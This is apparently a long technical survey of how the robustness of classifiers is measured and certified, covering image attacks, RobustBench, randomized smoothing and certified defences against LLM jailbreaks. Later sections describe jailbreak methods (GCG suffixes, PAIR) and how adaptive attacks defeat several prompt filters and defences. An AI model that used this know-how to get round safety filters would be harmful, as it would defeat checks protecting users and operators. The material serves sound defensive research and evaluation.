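The result depends on how testers measure distance. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel. Suppose one attacker raises every value by 8 out of 255, and another turns a single black pixel white. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distances are as follows.

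| Distance | Every value raised by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any value (ℓ∞) | 0.031 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance (ℓ₂) | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| Number of values changed (ℓ₀) | 3,072 | 3 |

The straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is almost the same for both images, although one is slightly brighter all over and the other has a white dot. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a robust classifier has to withstand the first change but may fail on the second. A claim of robustness therefore needs to state the type of distance and the limit.

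The limit also has to be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every value by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey. They therefore doubt an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy with a limit of 0.7.

### Robust accuracy and the smallest flipping change

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Testers can calculate it for a range of limits on the size of the change and plot the results as a curve. At a limit of zero, it equals ordinary accuracy.

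They can also ask, for each image, how small a change is enough to produce a wrong label. Call this smallest flipping change Δ, and set it to zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong. The two measures are related:

robust accuracy at limit ε = share of images with Δ > ε

Suppose the smallest changes that make a model misclassify each of five images are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is 80% with no changes allowed, 60% at a limit of 2, 40% at 4 and 20% at 8. The average of the five smallest changes is 4, which equals the area under the full curve of robust accuracy against the limit.

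A single point on the curve can be misleading. If changes of size 1 are enough to make one classifier misclassify every image, and another classifier requires changes of size 7, both have a robust accuracy of 0% at a limit of 8. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to withstand changes of up to 0.3. Its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit, which a test at 0.3 alone would not have shown.

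The average size of the smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction can also be misleading. Szegedy and colleagues raised this average from 0.062 to 0.14 for a simple classifier by penalising large weights, but its error rate on new, unaltered images also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

Neither measure is easy to compute. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, which means no known method is efficient in every case.

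### The CLEVER score

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that estimates how large the smallest flipping change must be without running an attack. It starts from the margin, which is the classifier's score for its chosen label minus its score for a rival label. If the margin is 3 and can fall by at most 6 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.5 can make the rival win. In general,

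Δ ≥ min over rivals *j* of (margin over *j*) / *L*ⱼ

where *L*ⱼ is the steepest slope of that margin anywhere near the image. Nobody can check the slope at every point, so CLEVER estimates it from 500 batches of 1,024 random points. It keeps the steepest slope in each batch and uses extreme value theory, described in the previous section, to estimate the maximum that these slopes approach.

The score was usually smaller than the changes that attacks needed, as a lower bound should be. But for Inception-v3, a large image classifier, it was larger than a successful attack's change on up to 25% of images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small, but a true lower bound would never exceed the change made by a successful attack.

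Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." He gives the example of an undefended network with an extra step that rounds each input pixel value. The output then changes only in sudden jumps, so the slope is zero at almost every random point, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. CLEVER's formula doesn't apply to functions with jumps, but replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp makes the formula apply and still produces a misleadingly high score, with nothing to warn the tester.

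In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replaced steps such as rounding with a smooth function when calculating the slopes. That helps if testers know about the step, a case Goodfellow had already allowed for. The score is still an estimate, and a tester can't tell from the score alone when it is too high.

### Bounds from attacks and certificates

Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. Suppose testers evaluate a classifier on 100 images, with a fixed limit on how much each image can be changed. Certificates prove that 40 images keep the correct label under every allowed change. The best available attack fails on 55 images, including those 40. The classifier mislabels the other 45, either under attack or from the start. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 40% and 55%.

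The remaining 15 images are undecided. If a stronger attack flips the model's prediction on five of them, the upper bound falls to 50%. If a better proof then covers eight of the other ten, the lower bound rises to 48%. Attacks and proofs also bound the smallest change that flips the prediction on a single image. If a certificate covers changes up to 2/255 and an attack succeeds with a change of 6/255, the smallest such change lies between those two values.

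The bounds can be very close. For one MNIST classifier with a limit of 0.3, a certificate covered 93.32% of the test images, and the classifier still labeled 93.96% correctly under the attacks in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a CIFAR-10 classifier with bounds of 32.24% and 32.64%. But the classifier's developers trained it to be easy to certify, and it labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Croce and colleagues say that certificates often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for classifiers not trained for certification, so RobustBench reports only the upper bound.

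### How RobustBench standardised the upper bound

Developers often tested their models with attacks that were too weak, so Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack to replace them. It is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are gradient searches that adjust their step size automatically, the third searches for the smallest change that flips the model's prediction, and the fourth tries random changes without using gradients. A model counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail.

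In tests of 49 classifiers from recent papers, robust accuracy was lower than the developers had reported in all but one case, and by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. For a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, the developers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Four attacks run separately each left between 20.4% and 79.3% of images correctly labelled, and together they left 18.5%. A more thorough attack later reduced this to 7.4%.

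Because such gaps remain possible, RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and ranks each classifier by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it. It normally excludes classifiers that use randomness, have zero gradients or run a search on each input, because AutoAttack may fail on these for reasons unrelated to robustness.

The table shows results from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

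| Classifier | Correct on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in March 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Current leader, published in 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the same leader in June 2026. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on this leaderboard, none published after 2024. There may therefore be better classifiers that nobody has submitted. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 labels instead of ten, RobustBench's leader reaches only 42.66%.

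### Whether small changes are the right test

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers have little reason to keep their changes small. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result, and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The researchers looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes and found none.

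Some changes that people barely notice also fall outside a small distance. Shifting an image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every pixel value by the maximum amount. Gilmer and colleagues drew random lines across MNIST digits and needed a median of six tries to fool a classifier that nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit.

An attacker may not need to alter any images, and can instead submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this a test set attack. In the table above, the undefended classifier mislabels 5.2% of unaltered images and the one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method mislabels 12.9%, so the defence makes this attack easier.

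Whether a defence is worth its cost in accuracy depends on how common attacks are. If a share *q* of images comes from attackers who stay within the limit, overall accuracy is

(1 − *q*) × ordinary accuracy + *q* × robust accuracy

By this formula, Mądry and colleagues' method beats no defence only if *q* is above about 15%, while the current leader needs only 1.5%.

Croce and colleagues consider resistance to small changes necessary for robustness, but not sufficient. An attacker who can make any change to an image file can also make a small one, so robust accuracy against that attacker can't be higher than against one limited to small changes. This argument is convincing for uploaded files, but weaker for an attacker who can only alter a road sign in front of a camera and can't control individual pixels.

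It is less clear how much passing the test helps against other attacks. According to Gilmer and colleagues, training against small changes had not improved robustness under other threat models. Croce and colleagues cite later work in which such training did improve robustness to some kinds of change it had not included.

### Why distance fits text badly

For images, a small enough distance generally ensures that the right answer stays the same, but the usual measures of distance between texts don't ensure this. For example, if each word counts as one token, deleting a single token, "not", from "The mushrooms are not safe to eat" reverses its meaning.

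| New version | Meaning | Edit distance | Changed tokens | Added suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mushrooms are now safe to eat | Reversed | 1 | 1 | Not allowed |
| Anyone who swallows these fungi will fall ill | Much the same | 8 | 8 | Not allowed |
| Sadly, the mushrooms are not safe to eat | Same | 1 | 8 | Not allowed |
| The mushrooms are not safe to eat raw | Different | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Here it counts whole words, but it can also count characters. The number of changed tokens is the number of positions where the two texts differ, so one extra word at the start changes every position. By both measures, the version that reverses the meaning is closer to the original than the paraphrase that preserves it.

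An attacker who can only add a suffix of limited length can still change what the message asks for. Chen and colleagues give the example of a harmful request followed by an instruction to refuse and explain the danger. A filter may be right to let this message through, but the test would count that as a successful attack.

Another option is to measure the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent texts. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a paraphrase can be close to the original even if they share no words. However, two sentences may also be close if they are identical except that one says "not safe" and the other says "now safe". The distance depends on the model that computes the embeddings, and an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

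A distance limit makes sense for some attacks on text. A spammer who misspells words to get past a filter can't change too many letters, or the advertisement will become unreadable. But Rando and colleagues noted that a jailbreak doesn't have to stay close to any original text.

For the homework tutor, testers could instead allow every message that still seeks the answer to question 4, whatever its wording. That would match the threat better than any distance limit, but a judge would have to decide whether each message still seeks the answer, and the judge may be wrong. A program can check whether an image is within 8/255 of another by subtraction.

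## How a robustness certificate is computed

The certificates that gave lower bounds in the previous section are proofs. Each one establishes that a classifier's decision on one input stays the same under every change in a stated set. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, define the radius that an ideal certificate would reach as

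*r*(*x*) = the largest δ such that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever *D*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ δ

Here *f* is the classifier and *D* is the measure of distance. For a correctly labelled image, this radius equals Δ, the size of the smallest change that flips the classifier's output, as described in the previous section. Since Δ is hard to compute, most methods prove a smaller radius.

The definition of the radius doesn't depend on the correct label, so a classifier that calls every picture a cat has an infinite radius on every picture, including pictures of dogs. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, a certificate proves only that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given value. Each certificate applies to only one image,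 so a second photograph of the same sign needs its own.

### Exact verification

Many neural networks consist of units that each add up their inputs with fixed weights, then output the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Apart from this choice between two cases, the network is linear, so a program can write it as a list of equations.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) turns verification into a constraint problem. It combines the network's equations with the limits on the input and a condition for failure, for example that a rival label scores at least as high as the chosen one. A solver then searches for an input that satisfies all of these constraints. Any input it finds is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is the certificate.

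A simple example is a network that takes one input *x* between −1 and 1 and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*). Checking all four combinations of the units being on or off proves that the sum never exceeds 1. If only the first unit is on, the sum is *x*, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the sum is −*x*, which is also at most 1. The units can be both on or both off only when *x* is 0, and then the sum is 0.

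Each case is an ordinary linear problem that a computer can solve quickly, but a network with *n* units has up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz and colleagues proved that the overall problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

Their program, Reluplex, avoids most of the cases. It lets a unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits the problem in two only after repairing the same unit five times. It also looks for units that must stay on or off given the limits on the input. After it had split on about 10% of the units, this check often settled all the others. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which describes a framework for verifying image-processing networks, also notes that many problems need no splitting.

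Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 prototype networks, each with 300 units, for preventing collisions between drones. For 42 of them, they proved that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" in a set of situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. This took an average of 11 minutes per network. Checking a different property, about distant and slower aircraft, took an average of 2.7 hours on 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on the other four.

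A third property was false for 35 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable. They had specified the wrong requirement, and a proof can't reveal that mistake when the networks meet the requirement.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports that exact methods had scaled to networks with about 100,000 units, but only if training had limited what those networks could learn.

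### Bound propagation

A cheaper approach is to calculate a range for each unit, one layer at a time, and ignore how the units depend on one another. Suppose two inputs each lie in the range 0.5 ± 0.1, and a unit computes

*y* = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.1

The smallest possible *y* combines the smallest *x*₁ with the largest *x*₂, and the largest *y* does the opposite:

2 × 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.3

2 × 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.9

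So *y* lies between 0.3 and 0.9. If *y* is the chosen label's score minus the score of the only other label, this is a certificate, because *y* stays positive for every allowed input. If *y* is instead the input to a unit in a deeper network, that unit is always on, and an exact solver doesn't need to consider its on and off cases separately.

In this example the range is exact, but the next step can lose information. If a later unit subtracts *y* from itself, the answer is always 0. But a program that tracks only the range of *y* has to allow for the first *y* being 0.3 while the second is 0.9, or the reverse, so it gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. The same thing happens in the two-unit network above. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculated range for their sum goes up to 2, although the exact method showed that the maximum is 1.

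These errors compound with depth. If each layer receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and passes on *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*, then after two layers the numbers are 2*a* and 2*b*. Their true ranges have doubled, but the calculated ranges have quadrupled. After ten layers, the calculated ranges are 32 times as wide as the true ones.

When the final range includes zero, the method can't certify the image, even if no adversarial example exists. Researchers have developed tighter methods that track some of the links between units, and they also train networks so that the ranges stay narrow. But Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier team's finding that such training often drives many of a network's weights to zero, which leaves the network less able to learn. None of these methods had worked on a network good enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs with 1,000 labels.

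### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing doesn't analyse the inside of the network at all. It builds a new classifier from an existing one by taking a vote, and the certificate applies to the new classifier. Cohen and colleagues certify an image as follows:

1. Make 100 copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
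2. Run the original classifier on the copies and note the most common label.
3. Make a much larger number of new noisy copies, such as 100,000, and count how many get that label.
4. From the count, calculate a lower bound *p* on the label's true share of the vote.
5. If *p* is above one half, report the label with the radius below. Otherwise, abstain.

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *z* standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, 99% of the curve lies below 2.33 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The radius is a straight-line (ℓ₂) distance, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

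The formula works because an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small. A classifier that gave one label to 99% of the old cloud can't give it to very few copies in the new one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even for that classifier, the label's share after a change of size δ is

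Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ)

In the example, a change of size 1 leaves the label with at least 63% of the vote. At size 1.16 this minimum falls to 50%, and the guarantee ends. The calculation assumes the worst possible classifier, so it holds for any network, however large. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) likewise notes that, for a given level of noise, the bounds depend only on the vote share and the size of the change. Cohen and colleagues proved that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares.

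The certified radius can be larger if the formula accounts for how the votes for the other labels divide. If the winner has 60% of the vote and no other label has more than 10%, this fuller formula gives a radius of 0.77σ. The simpler version gives 0.25σ because it assumes that a single rival has the other 40%.

The vote can use a threshold other than a majority. Delattre and colleagues consider a filter that flags an input as unsafe when more than a share τ of its noisy copies look unsafe. The radius for a flagged input is then σ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With τ = 10% and the same σ and *p* as before, this radius grows from 1.16 to 1.80. But a "safe" verdict becomes easier to overturn. If 1% of the copies look unsafe, the radius for that verdict falls from 1.16 to 0.52.

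### How large a certified change is

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Within a radius of 0.5, an attacker can change one of them by half its range, or all of them by about a third of 1/255. Under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in the previous section, the altered photograph can be a straight-line distance of up to about 12 from the original. A certificate with a radius of 0.5 therefore covers only a small part of the changes that limit allows.

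The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the noise on such a photograph has a typical length of about 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16. But its typical size in any one direction, including the one the attacker chooses, is only 0.5.

### Proof with high probability

Nobody can calculate the exact vote share for a large network, so the certificate depends on a sample. Suppose all *n* noisy copies get the same label. At 99.9% confidence, the lower bound on the true share is the value of *p* for which a unanimous vote would have a 0.1% chance:

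*pⁿ* = 0.001

This is the reasoning behind the rule of three, applied at a stricter confidence level. It limits the certified radius even for a classifier that gives every image the same label.

| Unanimous votes | Lower bound on the share | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9993% | 4.35σ |

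Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the radius than the one before. A larger sample also increases the radius when the vote isn't unanimous, provided the same share of copies agree. If σ is 0.5 and 990 of 1,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.99, compared with 1.16 if the true share were known to be 99%. If 99,000 of 100,000 agree, it is just under 1.15.

Exact verification and bound propagation give deterministic proofs. With randomized smoothing at 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong on average, because the noise happened to make the label look more popular than it is. A correct certificate covers every change within the radius, including the most damaging one, so the 0.1% is not an attacker's chance of success. Lowering the risk of a wrong certificate only slightly reduces the certified radius. At a risk of one in a million, 100,000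 unanimous votes still certify a radius of 3.64σ.

Deterministic proofs can also fail in practice. Reluplex rounds numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues concede that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result.

A smoothed classifier's certificate describes the vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, but a deployed system has to decide from a limited number. If no label is clearly ahead, it abstains. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, Cohen and colleagues' classifier abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius can't change the winner of the full vote, but can make abstentions much more common by choosing a change that leaves the right label with only just over half the vote.

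### Choosing the amount of noise

More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote share, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers the share. Suppose a label wins 99% of the vote at σ = 0.25, 95% at σ = 0.5 and 70% at σ = 1. The radii are 0.58, 0.82 and 0.52, so σ = 0.5 gives the largest radius for this image.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy for three noise levels. At radius 0, certified accuracy is the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images.

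| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The zeros result from the limited number of samples, not from successful attacks. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image, so no certified radius could exceed 3.2σ, which is 0.8 at the lowest noise level and 1.6 at the middle one.

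Choosing the noise level separately for each image can reduce the trade-off, but an attacker might then change the image in a way that changes the choice. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore certifies the choice as well, using a second smoothed classifier that predicts the best noise level. The final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' certified radii, and the risks of error in the two certificates add up.

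At radius 0.5, the new method certified 60.6% of ImageNet images, while an existing classifier without the new method's fine-tuning certified 64.4% with σ fixed at 0.5 and 47.8% with σ fixed at 1. At radius 2, the new method certified 17.0%, and the existing classifier certified 0% and 24.0% at the same two σ levels. The new method's results therefore fell between those of the two fixed levels at both radii. On smaller images, it took 60% longer than ordinary smoothing.

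### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The first certified classifier for ImageNet also used random noise, but with a weaker formula for the radius. It reached a certified accuracy of 16% at radius 0.5 in Carlini and colleagues' comparison. Cohen and colleagues reached 49% in 2019 with the better formula. They trained their network on noisy images because ordinary classifiers do badly on them.

By 2022, better training had raised the figure to 57%. Carlini and colleagues then reached 71.1% without training any models themselves. They used a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use to turn noise into pictures, to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. The certificate remains valid because the formula works for any classifier, and the cleaning step becomes part of the classifier.

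In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) cleaned each noisy copy 40 times with different random seeds and took a vote on the results, which raised certified accuracy to 77.8%. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) cleaned each copy once in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, but trained the classifier on the noise that misled it most after cleaning.

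| Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (2019) | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Cleaning with a diffusion model (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Repeated cleaning and voting (2022) | 84.0% | 77.8% | 67.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Cleaning, with training on the worst noise (2025) | 79% | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

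Each column uses the best noise level for that radius, so no single classifier achieves all the accuracies in a row. The accuracy on unaltered images is for the noise level used at radius 0.5.

The highest figure in the table at radius 0.5 is still the 77.8% from 2022, and at radius 3 it is the 29% from 2025. It is hard to say which method is best. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim the state of the art, but they used a smaller classifier than Xiao and colleagues and tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 74% has a margin of error of about nine points. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang (2024) claims the best results among methods that clean the image first, after retraining only about 1% of the classifier's parameters.

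At small radii, certified accuracy is now only modestly lower than ordinary accuracy. The classifier that both 2022 teams used labels 88.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly without any noise. Repeated cleaning and voting lowers this to 84.0%, and requiring a certificate at radius 0.5 lowers it to 77.8%. At radius 3, the best method in the table gives a correct, certified label to fewer than a third of the photographs. Carlini and colleagues suggest one reason is that a diffusion model given a very noisy image may generate details that belong to a different label.

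### The computing cost

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify a photograph using 100,000 copies of it. Making a prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds because 100 copies were enough.

The later methods use much larger networks. Carlini and colleagues' two models have 857 million parameters in total and took 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. With 10,000 copies, one certificate would take about eight minutes if that time covers a whole batch, or four hours if it covers a single copy. Xiao and colleagues used ten cleaning steps for each of their 40 votes, so certifying one photograph with 10,000 copies would take four million runs of the diffusion model. They acknowledge that their method requires a lot of computation.

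*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of copies can be enough, with little loss. This is plausible for small radii. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.5 is 2σ, which about 300 unanimous votes can certify at 99.9% confidence. The claim can't be true for radii near 3.8σ, which need about 100,000 votes even if they all agree.

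*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) approximates most of the network by a linear function near the image, calculates how noise would affect the output, and draws votes from the result. This replaces running the network on noisy copies, and it made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. The paper maintains that the guarantee is still valid, but the confidence bound covers only chance variation in the draws. If the linear approximation is poor, the real network's vote share may be lower than the calculated bound, and more draws won't reveal the error.

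## Why certificates have not scaled to language models

A certificate for a language model would prove that no change of a stated size to a prompt can make the model give a forbidden answer. Researchers have published proofs aimed at this goal since 2023, but nearly all of them cover only a filter that labels a prompt harmful or harmless. Like an image classifier, a filter gives one of a few fixed answers. For harmful requests, the proofs usually cover changes to only a few tokens, unless the attacker can add text only in a known place.

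### Erasing what the attacker added

In 2023 Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence that assumes the attacker adds tokens to a harmful request. The defender erases every possible addition in turn, runs a filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens at the end, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the defence blocks the prompt whenever the filter flags that request. The proof works for any filter and involves no random sampling.

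The number of versions depends on where the attacker could have added tokens. The table shows this number for a prompt of 100 tokens, up to 20 of which the attacker added.

| Position of the added tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one unbroken block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

At a million per second, the checks in the last row would take about 22 million years. Allowing only three scattered tokens reduces the number of checks to 166,751, which is still far too many for a chatbot.

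Every extra version is also another chance to block a harmless prompt. "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" becomes "How do I kill a child" when the last three words are erased. If the filter had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each version, independently of the others, checking 21 versions would block about 19% of harmless prompts. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it.

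### Voting on altered copies

SmoothLLM (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) protects the model's own responses. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. If most of the responses are refusals, the user gets a refusal. A few random changes are often enough to break the strings that GCG computes. The guarantee depends on the stronger assumption that a suffix always fails once *k* or more of its characters have changed.

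Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two open models with 7 billion parameters, using GCG and PAIR. The attack success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters changed, but it levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted curve flattens out at 1.3%. They therefore allow a share ε of the altered copies to keep working, and calculate the chance α that one copy defeats the attack:

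α ≥ (1 − ε) × Pr[at least *k* of the changed characters fall in the suffix]

In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 24 of the 240. With *k* = 6, at least six of the changes fall in the suffix 97.8% of the time. If ε is 5%, α is at least 92.9%. A majority vote over three copies would then defeat the attack at least 98.6% of the time, and more copies would raise that figure.

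This calculation treats the copies as independent, although ε comes from an average over many attacks. If 5% of suffixes survive any random change and the rest never do, the measured ε is still 5%, but the defence fails against that 5% however many copies it uses. An attacker who knew about the defence would look for these suffixes, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt. Their result is better understood as a forecast for attacks like the ones they measured than as a certificate, which has to cover attacks that nobody has tried.

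### How much random deletion can prove

Randomized smoothing needs no assumption about the attack. For text, deleting or masking random tokens can take the place of the noise that the method adds to images. Suppose a filter gets a random 20 of a prompt's 100 tokens, and its final verdict is the majority over all such samples. If an attacker alters *r* tokens, any sample that contains none of them is the same as before. The share of such samples is

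ρ = C(100 − *r*, 20) / C(100, 20)

| Altered tokens | Share of samples that miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 0.403 |
| 20 | 0.007 |

In the worst case, the filter misjudges every sample that contains an altered token. Even if it judged every sample correctly before the attack, only a share ρ of the votes would then be correct, so the guarantee covers at most three altered tokens. Swapping *r* and the sample size doesn't change ρ, so to certify 20 altered tokens, the filter would have to judge the 100-token prompt from only three of its tokens.

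Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, report much larger radii. They hide random tokens of the user's message from Llama 3 8B, leave the developer's instructions intact, and fine-tune the model to recognise harmful requests from what remains. They report that the certificates cover more than 14 altered tokens on average when the model receives 70% of the tokens.

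That figure can't be right, because when the model gets 70% of the tokens, a single altered token appears in 70% of the samples and could swing the vote. The paper's theorem requires the winner's lead in the vote to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the condition derived in its proof is 2 − 2ρ. Under the proof's condition, the method certifies nothing when the model gets half the tokens or more, at most one altered token when it gets 30%, and at most six when it gets 10%. Even under the mistaken condition, the method can certify at most seven at 70% with the paper's 100,000 samples.

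The same paper measured how deleting tokens affects the model's usefulness. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, the model scored 68.3% with 90% of the tokens and 34.2% with 10%. The settings that could support a real certificate are therefore the ones at which the model is least useful. Cheng and colleagues also found that GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2% at the 70% setting. The mistake in the theorem doesn't affect that measurement, but the measurement covers only one attack and doesn't establish robustness to others.

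### Blocking on slight suspicion

A filter can block a prompt if even a tiny share of its altered copies looks harmful, instead of requiring a majority. Chen and colleagues studied such filters, and their paper gives the most detailed lower bounds so far for harmful requests to language models.

Their attacks show why proofs are needed. The four defences they tested that involve no randomness were a filter for unnatural text, example refusals placed in the prompt, a reminder to behave responsibly, and an optimised protective text. On Llama 3 8B, each resisted between 82% and 100% of requests under six attacks prepared against the undefended model. All four failed almost completely once the attack took the whole defended system into account.

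To get a lower bound for a defence that alters the input at random, the researchers mask each token with probability β, let a second model fill in the gaps, and run a filter on the result. If an attacker alters *d* tokens, all of them end up masked in a share β^*d* of the copies. When the filter flags a share *p* of copies before the attack, the share afterwards is at least

*p* − (1 − β^*d*)

With β = 0.1 and a perfect filter, this minimum is 10% for one altered token, 1% for two, 0.1% for three and 0.01% for four. The researchers block a prompt if more than 0.0046% of its copies look harmful, so the certificate can cover up to four altered tokens. A majority vote with the same masking would not certify robustness to even one altered token.

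The certificate shrinks quickly as the filter makes more mistakes. It covers three altered tokens if the filter flags 99.99% of copies before the attack, one if it flags 99%, and none if it flags 90%. For an image classifier with Gaussian noise, a vote share of 90% would still give a useful radius, because a slightly altered image produces nearly the same distribution of noisy copies as the original. A prompt with one altered token, however, shares only a tenth of its masked copies with the original.

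The table gives the average radius on 50 harmful requests for filters built from four models. The radius is in tokens for the first two rows and in characters for the last, where the filter alters the text as SmoothLLM does.

| Kind of noise | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| Replacing tokens at random | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 |
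| Replacing characters at random | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 |

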